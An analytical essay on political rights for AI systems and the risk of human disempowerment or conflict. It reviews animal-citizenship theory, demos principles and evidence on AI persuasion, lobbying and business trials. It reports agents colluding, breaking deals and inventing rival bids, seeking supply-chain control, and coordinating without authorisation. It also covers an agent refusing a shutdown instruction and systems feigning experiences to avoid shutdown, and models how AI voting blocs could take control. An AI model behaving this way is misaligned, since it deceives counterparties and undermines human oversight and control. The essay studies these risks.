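# Political Rights for AI Systems, Human Disempowerment and the Risk of Conflict

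## What would political rights for an AI system be, and why is the case unlike that of animals?

Political rights are rights to take part in collective decisions. They cover voting, standing for and holding office, political speech, association, petition and campaign spending. Democracies reserve the full set for adult human citizens, and political theorists have mostly argued about which humans should have them. Some theorists have since proposed citizenship for domesticated animals, and there is a smaller, still young literature on political rights for AI systems, meaning software that can pursue goals with some independence from the people who run it. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey chapter that has not yet been peer reviewed, treats even the possibility of AI rights as contested.

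### Three families of rights

The phrase "AI rights" covers several different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Welfare protections are rights against certain bad treatment, such as needless harm, and they give their holder no power over anybody else. A dog has them wherever cruelty to dogs is a crime, though lawyers dispute whether the dog strictly holds a right, since many cruelty laws only place duties on people. The dog cannot own its kennel or sue the person who kicked it. Private-law rights are rights to make contracts, own property and go to court over a harm. A company has all of these, so it can buy a factory and sue a supplier. It has no welfare protections, because it feels nothing, and it cannot vote. Adult citizens have political rights, such as the vote, and normally have the other two kinds as well.

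Humans, too, can hold one family of rights without another. In GBS Schweiz's *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, an interview, the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka imagines a plane landing at an airport. Nobody may kill or torture any of the passengers, but whether they may stay, work or vote depends on whether they are citizens, foreign students, asylum seekers or tourists. The tourist can still sign a hotel contract and sue over it. A ten-year-old citizen can inherit a house but cannot vote. It is also possible to hold some political rights without others. Companies in the United States may spend money to influence elections but cannot vote in them.

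Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law, and legislatures can decide which rights and duties come with it. New Zealand, for example, has given legal personhood to a river. Protecting an AI system from needless deletion, letting it hold a bank account and giving it a seat in parliament are therefore three separate proposals, and someone can accept one and reject another.

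### Citizenship for cows

The best-known case for bringing non-humans into the political community is *Zoopolis* (2011), by Kymlicka and the independent researcher Sue Donaldson. Earlier animal rights theory mostly asked which rights follow from an animal's capacities, above all sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that sentience alone is enough for inviolable rights to life and liberty, but they think this approach leaves out the relations between animals and people. A dog and a wolf have the same moral standing, but humans bred the dog to depend on them, and that history creates duties to the dog that nobody has to the wolf.

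So they sort animals by their relationship to human society. Domesticated animals become co-citizens. Wild animals living at a distance become something like foreign nations, with sovereignty over their own territory and a claim against invasion. Crows, raccoons and other wild animals that live among people become denizens, who have a right to stay but take no part in the scheme of cooperation that citizens share. The book was responding to abolitionists, who, as *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014) explains, hold that humans inevitably exploit the animals they domesticate. Some abolitionists conclude that domesticated species should die out.

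The argument for citizenship rests on an analogy with caste. Humans took domesticated animals out of the wild to serve them, bred them for dependence and closed off any early return. Where a society has done this to human beings, as with slaves and indentured labourers, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) argue in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* that justice requires full membership, and that sending the descendants away would not be an adequate remedy. Membership would give the animals residency, rescue from fire and flood, health care, safe working conditions, retirement, and a claim to have their interests count when society works out the common good. It would also bring duties. Dogs must learn not to bite, and sheep may be asked to graze around solar panels.

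Hardly any of this requires voting. Domesticated animals would take part through people who interpret them. Kymlicka points to guardianship, trusteeship and "dependent agency" as models, which theorists developed for humans such as children and people with cognitive disabilities. In dependent agency, a helper who knows someone well works out and voices what that person wants.

The case of two oxen at Green Mountain College in Vermont shows how much animals depend on the people who interpret their wishes. Bill and Lou had ploughed the college's fields for ten years when Lou injured a leg and Bill refused to work beside a new ox. The college decided to turn both into hamburgers for its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college declined, claiming among other things that the oxen would find the move too stressful. Kymlicka and Donaldson dismiss this claim as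 self-interested projection, which seems right. Yet the oxen could do nothing more themselves, and the remedy Kymlicka and Donaldson propose is better interpreters, who would give animals real options and watch what they choose.

Kymlicka and Donaldson concede that their scheme has a weakness, because domesticated animals cannot vote, debate, mobilise or rebel, and their citizenship depends on human good will. This weakness safeguards human control. A cow's right to pasture takes effect only when some person notices what the cow wants, argues for it and persuades other people, any of whom can refuse. The cow cannot save up its gains, hire an advocate, trade support with other animals, or use this year's law to obtain a stronger one next year. Chickens outnumber people several times over, but their numbers do not threaten human control. Human trustees might well abuse their position by claiming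 to speak for millions of hens, but any power gained would go to humans.

The criticism of the theory fits this picture, since it does not raise the possibility that animals might take power. A review in Books and Ideas objected that animals lack responsibility and accountability, and described them as irreducibly innocent. The worry about democracy that Kymlicka and Donaldson answer at length goes back to Plato, who saw unruly beasts in the city as a sign that it was sliding towards tyranny. They reply that dogs and oxen are fairly good at keeping to shared norms, and that citizenship should depend on this responsiveness to norms rather than on skill in rational debate.

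Donaldson and Kymlicka's recent work gives animals a more active part. *Political Animals* describes a troop of olive baboons that grew more tolerant after tuberculosis killed its dominant males, and that kept its gentler customs even after all the original survivors had died. In *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson told the philosopher Eva Meijer that she and Kymlicka reject the idea of animals as wards on whose behalf humans act. She also said they had given up the word "sovereignty" for wild animals because some readers took it as a defence of the nation state, and they now write of self-government. But for domesticated animals, the politics they propose is local and face to face. At some farm sanctuaries the animals show by their behaviour that they would use a larger pond or more shelter, and the staff respond, though the animals still depend on them to do the work.

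Developers make an AI system, shape it to be useful, and build it into the economy, and like the cow it has no independent existence to fall back on. The caste argument therefore applies to it readily, provided that it is sentient, which nobody has shown. (Donaldson and Kymlicka write about animals and make no such claim for machines.) But the safeguard in the cow's case does not carry over. Their test of whether citizenship is feasible is a capacity for trust, communication and cooperation with humans. A system that passed this test by arguing fluently in human language would need no interpreter, and if it could also lobby, organise and build up wealth, it could influence the people whose refusal can block the cow's claims.

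### Who belongs to the demos

Political theorists call the people entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions the demos, and there are two competing principles for deciding who belongs to it. Under the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, those bound by the decision should have a say, which usually means those under the law. A farmer downriver from another country's dam would have a say in decisions about the dam under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected one.

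Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg applied both principles to AI and found that, as theorists usually state them, they include far too much. An AI system is organised towards goals, so in a thin sense it has interests that regulation can help or hinder, but the same is true of a virus. To exclude viruses, a defender of the all-affected principle has to say which interests deserve political concern. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg call a being with such interests a political patient. They consider autonomy, the capacity to form and pursue a plan of life, as the qualifying property, but this would exclude young children and people with severe intellectual disabilities and imply that their interests do not count politically at all. They find consciousness a more plausible threshold, so the all-affected principle gives an AI system no claim until it has experiences.

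Under the all-subjected principle, the missing condition concerns agency, and how demanding it is depends on what being subject to the law involves. If it requires only legal personhood, a legislature could bring AI systems into the demos by statute, whatever their internal workings. If it also requires the ability to comply with the law, the condition is harder to meet. In 2017 the AI-and-law researcher Henry Prakken examined whether self-driving vehicles could obey Dutch traffic law, and found difficulties with rules that conflict, are vague or have an open scope. His study predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence about them, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg themselves expect AI systems to be able to comply.

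The most demanding version adds that the subject must be able to recognise the law's authority as legitimate. Most people avoid murder, just as most people avoid jumping off high buildings, and the two patterns look similar from the outside. But someone who avoids a crime because it is against the law treats the law itself as a reason, not merely as a danger to avoid. That takes moral judgement, which Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg think it uncertain that any future AI will have.

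They conclude that membership requires both patiency and agency. A machine that could suffer but not make moral judgements would resemble an animal, while one with good moral judgement but no experiences would have nothing of its own at stake.

These conditions concern entitlement, and Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg deliberately set feasibility aside. An AI system could meet all of them and still have enough copies, all with the same aims, to outnumber all other voters. Neither principle addresses this problem, because theorists framed both for human beings, who are born one at a time and disagree with each other.

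### Misaligned and divergent systems

How such a voter would vote depends on its aims. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers or the public do not want. The misalignment may be small, as in a trading system that learned to conceal losses because training rewarded it, or large, as in a system that would use public office to stop anybody from retraining it. A divergent AI has no hostile goals, but its interests or priorities differ from those of most humans. It may be honest and law-abiding and still put cheap electricity before farmland, for example, or protection from deletion before pensions.

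Humans diverge from one another all the time, and elections exist partly to cope with this. The distinction between divergence and misalignment matters because the remedies differ. Better training, or better ways of detecting concealed aims, might deal with misalignment, but a divergent system has no fault to detect and would be voting honestly in its own interest. In practice the two will be hard to tell apart. If a system strongly wished to avoid being switched off, someone who found the wish reasonable would see divergence, while a company that had tried to train it out would see misalignment.

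### Why one side's gain need not be the other's loss

AI systems could gain power without humans losing any, as the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He distinguishes power-to, a capacity to get things done, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. By AI empowerment, writers on AI risk usually mean that AI systems acquire power-to, in the form of things that help with almost any goal, such as money or useful technology. Power-over is always held over somebody, but one party can gain power-to without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, for example, and the patients who recover can do more with their lives as well. An argument that moves straight from "AI systems will gain power" to "humans will lose it" has switched from the first meaning to the second.

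Human disempowerment can take three forms in Bales's account. Domination is illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good has power over the players but doesn't dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. It comes closest to the sense of "human disempowerment" that matters for political rights, which is a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone uses force. Even if every human kept the vote, humanity would be disenfranchised in this sense if human votes no longer decided anything.

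Bales identifies ways AI empowerment could lead to these losses. AI systems might take resources that people need, or use their wealth to gain control over people, either for their labour or to stop them from interfering. The risk depends largely on how far-reaching a system's goals are. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share trade in the next minute has no reason to steer civilisation, but one that seeks unlimited money with no end date might. A weak system cannot control humans, and a very strong one may neither need their labour nor fear their resistance. A system is therefore most likely to have both the ability and a motive to control humans in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, which may not exist. Bales judges the case for radical disempowerment speculative and the question unsettled.

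Bales's subject is the seizure of power, whereas people would grant AI systems the vote. In his scheme, the vote also differs from a right to property. Private-law rights mostly add power-to. For example, an AI system that owned a patent and licensed it could leave its customers better off. A vote is a share in power over everyone whom the law binds, and the shares must add up to one. If N humans vote and M AI systems join them on equal terms, the human share of the electorate falls from 1 to N/(N + M). This alone is not domination, because majority rule can be legitimate, but the idea that everyone's power can grow together applies far less to voting than to commerce. Bales touches on this in a footnote about a mixed society in which AI systems hold most of the control. If they had moral status and owed their influence to their numbers, he writes, humanity's disenfranchisement might be just.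 It would not follow that people should welcome the prospect while they could still decide whether to create such systems.

Bales's analysis also has implications for peace. A system that wanted human labour, or wanted humans not to threaten it, could either trade or use force. Force is risky, since humans would retaliate, try to shut the system down and enlist other AI systems against it. Trade may be the better choice on purely selfish grounds, as it often is between nations. But a system without legal standing cannot own what it earns or go to court when the other side breaks a promise.

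One worry is that political rights would give AI systems, whether misaligned or merely divergent, a lawful route to control. They could campaign, bargain and vote their way to decisions that humans could no longer reverse. The other worry is that withholding rights invites conflict, because a system with no lawful way to protect its interests has less to lose by deceit or force. A government that addressed only one of these risks might increase the other, unless some rights can lower the risk of conflict without handing over control.

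## Can AI systems lobby, organise and build up wealth?

Worries about human disempowerment and conflict both assume that AI systems can argue for a cause, act together and gather resources. In trials in 2025 and 2026, AI systems out-argued expert humans in written conversation. They also made deals with one another, broke some of them, and ran small businesses, usually badly. In nearly every trial, people had given the system its task, so the results are far better evidence of ability than of motive.

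### Persuasion in writing

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

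The researchers recruited ordinary members of the public and three groups of skilled opponents: the top performers from a tournament that began with 1,154 people, 56 competitive debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each skilled group could win £1,000. The AI systems were commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

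| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) | AI's further lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Some people may be much more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. None matched the average AI result. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

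Speed seems to explain the AI systems' lead. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, 43 debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, where they could study their old transcripts and see what the AI system would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of about 50 words with a delay of about 92 seconds, the systems did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

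Opinion tended to move further in conversations that contained more factual claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. The AI systems' advantage disappeared when they were held to human speed, so they would benefit from a right to political speech with no limit on quantity.

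The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. People gave about 7 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and about 21 pence more after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

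These effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On donations, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Software can repeat conversations more easily than people can, though. In the first two experiments alone, the AI systems held 6,489 conversations at full speed, nearly two-thirds of a typical canvasser's career total.

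The setting also favoured the AI systems in some ways. Participants had volunteered for a paid study, and people who have not agreed to a 14-minute chat are harder to persuade. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer, which matters because the AI systems' advantage is speed. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers. A local organiser whom voters have known for years might do better, as might a lobbyist who can meet a minister in person.

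### Letters to legislators

The best-known field experiment on using AI to lobby officials dates from 2020. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators on six issues, including guns, policing and taxes. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, students wrote half of the emails and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other half. Kreps and Kriner used the reply rate to judge whether legislators could spot the machine-written emails. They reported for Brookings that the two rates differed by 2% overall and did not differ on three of the six issues.

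GPT-3 was a much weaker model than those in the persuasion experiments, so machine-written letters have probably become harder to detect since. But a reply shows only that a legislator's office took the email seriously enough to answer it, not how the legislator later voted. The emails also worked by passing as ordinary letters from the public. Legislators answer constituents partly because constituents vote, so an AI system writing under its own name would give them no such reason to reply unless it could vote too.

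More recent uses of AI involve conversations rather than letters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

### Deals between agents

A lobby also needs members who can agree on a position and stick to it. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether AI agents can do this comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. An agent is an AI model that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps. Andon Labs puts agents in charge of vending machines, some real and some simulated. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of its simulation, Vending-Bench, in which rival agents run machines for a simulated year and can email one another under pseudonyms.

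OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the July 2026 round. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, promising that everyone would sell out at a profit. When the others accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes.

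Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 cancelled a deal with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

The agents readily proposed joint action but were poor at keeping to it. One round among three models is too little to generalise from, and models differ in their behaviour. In June 2026 Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate in-house simulation. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 was more restrained and earned less.

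Tests by different organisations also give conflicting results. Five days before Andon Labs published its Opus 5 results, Anthropic said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Some models recognise that they are in a simulation, which might make the Andon Labs results less worrying. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that AI models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

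The rivals in these simulations had opposed interests because each was trying to maximise its own bank balance. Agents that share a goal avoid that problem, and many copies of one model working for the same operator may well share one, but they can still organise badly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a trial in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, staff added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage the first. Cash was supposed to stop Claudius from giving money away, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic noted that both ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed merchandise, was more successful.

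AI agents have also cooperated on a much larger scale without anyone planning it. In August 2026 METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had coordinated for days without authorisation while trying to get a better result on a test. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to the investigator Greenblatt (2026).

### Making money, and whose money it was

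Project Vend began in 2025 with an older Claude model. Under its prompt, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, the model was the owner of a vending machine and its task was to generate profits. It lost money. Anthropic's employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded in its first report that "we would not hire Claudius", the model's name in the project.

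The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models, a customer database, better web search and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before quoting them largely ended loss-making weeks. The business grew to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But Claudius still had no access to a payment system, so that a human would check each purchase, and it remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such deals. Though it had no authority to hire anyone, it offered another employee a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new AI manager, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for one of the names. Claudius then confused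 naming the manager with choosing one and announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. The agents in their newsroom started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism reported that these decisions ruined the business. An agent that gives in to whoever argues hardest will struggle to keep its money, even if it chooses its suppliers well.

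Simulations allow a cleaner comparison over time. The first paper, *Vending-Bench* (2025), describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, in which the agent could not stock its vending machine and looked for a support team that did not exist. It then sent an email announcing that the business had closed, and later complained about the fees it was still paying. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was finishing a simulated year with an average of $11,182, a record. It did so partly by being dishonest, including by inventing rival bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

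Petersson told Fortune in June that he doubted humans could do much better than AI at running the office vending machine. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, his company, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, and the best model has earned less than a fifth of that. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, is harder in another way, because the agent manages a network of machines and must pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents in the test did worse than a simple program that reordered stock by fixed rules.

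In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, managed by a Claude-based agent named Luna. Luna chose the stock, hired decorators, interviewed job candidates by phone and applied for credit, but it also bought far too many scented candles. The shop had lost about $13,000 early on, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which drew on Bloomberg. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a report that it was still losing money. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy, which it had written and then forgotten.

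Forgetting is a recurring weakness. Fortune's staff tested another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then bought everything the night before the event. This may help explain why AI systems do so much better at persuasion than at business. Quick recall of facts helps in a conversation of a few minutes, whereas running a business requires keeping accurate records for months and resisting people who want something for nothing. AI systems have improved at both since early 2025, so it is not safe to base long-term policy on these weaknesses.

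The website of Andon Market, a shop run by the AI agent Luna, calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique, and a quotation there is signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna legally owned nothing. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The lease alone commits the company to $270,000, far more than Luna's budget. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Luna was working for the company, so any wealth it built up would have belonged to Andon Labs. Companies might one day hold wealth on behalf of AI systems instead.

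### Whose aims were they pursuing?

The persuasion experiments and the vending trials show what AI systems can do when somebody gives them a goal. The systems in the persuasion experiments argued for positions that the researchers and debaters had chosen, and those in the vending trials were instructed to make a profit. No system argued for its own legal status or tried to keep what it earned.

A system that can change people's minds about taxation by presenting many facts could presumably do the same about rights for AI systems, although the audience might be more suspicious of an advocate with a personal stake. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But such a label identifies only the writer, and the audience may care more about who would gain from the message.

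Motive is harder to infer. Andon Labs described a return of "power-seeking" in Claude Fable 5, which planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer and described the plan in its reasoning as "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is power over somebody else in Bales's sense, but the agent sought it as a means to a larger bank balance, which the test rewarded. It would not have that reason on a task where controlling the supply chain was useless. The example is still worrying because it shows that an agent can pursue power without valuing it for its own sake. Almost any ambitious goal would give it a reason to do so, including one that a careless user had typed in.

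Models can also show restraint for different reasons. When Claude Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, it wrote that collusion was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, attributes the newer model's good behaviour to fear of consequences. If that is right, the model might behave worse when it expected none. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour, and a few quoted lines cannot establish why it behaved well.

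Some evidence counts against AI systems having a drive to acquire wealth. Anthropic suspected that many of the mistakes made by Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A system with that disposition gives its resources away. Developers could train the disposition out, and a company that wanted a profitable shopkeeper would have good reason to.

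The closest thing to self-interest in these trials came from Vendo, which refused when a member of Fortune's staff told it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Petersson, smiling, wondered whether a self-preservation instinct might be at work. The refusal may simply have been loyalty to Andon Labs, since a shopkeeper that closed whenever a customer demanded it would be useless. The same people had been trying to trick Vendo for some time, with requests for firearms and a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and it had turned those down too. An instruction to shut down from Andon Labs itself would have been a much better test.

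An AI system can have political effects without having motives of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive models could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer that stood to gain from legal rights for its AI systems, or a campaigner who sincerely believed in such rights, could direct a system to argue for them.

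A system acting for itself would also lack much of what people supplied in the trials. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people and paid them to listen. Andon Labs provided the lease, the bank card and the staff, and employees corrected mistakes before they became expensive. A misaligned system would have to obtain all this by deception or theft, which would give people a chance to notice. With rights to speak, associate and own property, it could seek the same things openly and use what it gained to get more.

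## How could lawful political rights lead to human loss of control?

A lawful route from political rights to human disempowerment would have four steps. People grant AI systems rights that give them power over others, the systems use those rights together, their combined influence changes the law, and by the time humans regret granting the rights, they can no longer withdraw them. If any step fails, people may have to live with an unusual lobby or some bad laws, but they can still steer their future. No system has to break the law or be misaligned, since a divergent AI could also follow this route.

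### Sympathy, courts and convenience

People are unlikely to offer the vote to an AI system that never asks for it. Many AI systems may be content to serve, but others may want freedom and claim rights. Lucius Caviola, who studies public attitudes to AI, calls this second group self-determining digital minds. A company might build one deliberately, because customers found companions without their own wishes unconvincing, or because a program imitating a dead relative would have to share the relative's wish to live. One might also arise by accident, if wanting independence helped an agent finish long tasks. Caviola describes several ways people could then voluntarily give such a system legal power.

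Sympathy is one way this could happen. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every evening for years, and hears that it is afraid of deletion, may come to think that switching it off is cruel and that refusing to pay it is a kind of slavery. This only requires people to believe that the system has experiences. They may be wrong, and a system seeking power would have a reason to mislead them.

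Courts could also act before any legislature does. A judge might read an existing statute or constitutional guarantee as covering certain AI systems, and a single ruling could create duties over wages, contracts and due process. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has ruled on AI systems so far, it treats them as objects. But the paper argues that some future systems should become legal persons, and it distinguishes two kinds. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates and can abolish. A human being is a natural person, who exists whatever the law provides and whom the law only recognises. Under international law and the laws of most states, that recognition automatically brings rights to life, due process, and freedom of conscience and speech.

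Whether a court treats an AI system as a kind of company or as a natural person matters a great deal for human control. A court that treated it as a company could grant it only the rights it needs for trade and litigation. Recognising it as a natural person would also give it the right to political speech, though no voter or legislator had considered the question. The ruling would not necessarily give the system a vote, since children and foreign residents are natural persons too and generally cannot vote.

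Even without sympathy for AI systems, a government might let them sign contracts and own property because business runs more smoothly that way, as it does with companies. These are only private-law rights, but they can lead to political ones. American companies received legal personality so that they could do business, and much later won in court the right to spend money on elections.

### What people want now, and what they may want later

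The public is far from supporting any of this. In June 2026 the firm Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 people for an American news service. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, the same share among Democrats and Republicans. Support reached 21% among people aged 18 to 29, but one poll cannot show whether they will keep that view as they grow older. The pollsters asked about legal rights in general and not about the right to vote, which would presumably be less popular.

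Public opinion could change once people meet systems that seem to have feelings. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people who work on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects to assume that the first digital mind, a computer system capable of subjective experience, would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants then forecast public opinion ten years after its creation. The median forecasts were that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, 50% would want them to have basic protection from harm, and 30% would want them to have civil rights such as self-ownership. Only one participant in ten expected a majority to support civil rights.

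Participants expected the digital minds themselves to ask for more than that. The median participant saw a 70% chance that at least 10,000 of them would consistently claim civil rights, a category in which Caviola and Saad included the vote. That is a low bar, since there might be millions of digital minds. The median estimate was also that 14% of AI systems built to converse with humans would regularly claim experiences they did not have. One reason participants gave was that a misaligned system might do so to win sympathy, avoid shutdown or gain more autonomy.

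Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. The forecasters also disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the chance that digital mind rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics was 37.5%, but the middle half of the estimates covered almost 59 percentage points. The survey is better evidence of what informed people think could happen than of how likely it is.

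If the forecasts are roughly right, a legislature that followed majority opinion would protect digital minds from harm in some countries and refuse them the vote nearly everywhere. But court rulings and commercial reforms do not need majority support. Legislators could also begin by granting rights in a narrow case that most people accept, such as a simulation of a dead citizen, and then find it awkward to explain why similar minds should not have the same rights.

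### How large a bloc would have to be

Once some AI systems can vote, the simplest way for them to gain power is to outnumber humans through copying. Electoral rules would have to define what counts as one voter. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey raised the problem of programs that run in parallel, merge their memories or stay inactive for long periods. If every running copy counted as a voter, whoever owned the most computers could create the most voters.

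AI systems could also gain influence well before they outnumbered humans, by being more united or more committed than any human group. Human movements lose members to tiredness, family life and quarrels over doctrine. A digital mind might stay more devoted to its cause than any person ever has, and its copies might all share that devotion.

A small voting bloc, a group whose members always vote the same way, can decide most ballots if the other voters are evenly divided and vote independently. Suppose that 1,000,000 humans vote on a yes-or-no question and that each decides by tossing a fair coin. The margin is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. Each voter adds either +1 or −1 to it, so its average is zero and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of 1,000,000, which is 1,000. A bloc decides the ballot whenever the human margin is smaller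 than the bloc. A bloc of 2,000, about 0.2% of the electorate, covers two standard deviations on either side of zero, so it decides about 95% of ballots.

That result overstates the bloc's power because it treats human votes as independent coin tosses, which cancel out almost perfectly among a million people and leave the human vote close to a tie every time. Real voters hear the same news, pay the same prices and follow the same parties, so their choices move together. Suppose the share of humans voting yes varies between ballots with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around 50%. A swing of one standard deviation moves 25,000 people from one side to the other and changes the margin by 50,000. The coin tosses add almost nothing to this. A bloc of 2,000 then decides only about 3% of ballots, and it would need about 34,000 members to decide half of them.

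| Size of bloc | Share of all voters | Ballots it decides if humans toss coins | Ballots it decides with shared swings | Ballots that go its way with shared swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 95% | 3% | 52% |
| 34,000 | 3.3% | nearly all | 50% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | nearly all | 95% | 98% |

The bloc gets the result it wants more often than its votes decide the outcome, because humans would have chosen that result anyway in half of the ballots it does not decide.

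The assumption about human voters matters even more in a large country. If 100 million humans vote by coin toss, the standard deviation is 10,000, so a bloc of 20,000 would decide 95% of ballots. If shared swings keep the same proportions, the standard deviation is 5 million and the bloc needs 10 million members. The coin-toss model therefore understates the bloc needed by a factor of about 500, and a few thousand AI voters could not run the United States. The realistic figure is still not very reassuring, because one AI system for every thirty humans would decide half of the ballots in this example, and a software company could supply that many.

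The calculation also favours the bloc by assuming that all its members vote the same way. If three-quarters voted one way and one-quarter the other, the bloc would need 68,000 members to have the same effect as 34,000 united voters. It is unknown whether AI voters would be more united than that. Copies of a single model might be, but agents built on rival companies' models readily broke their agreements in Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

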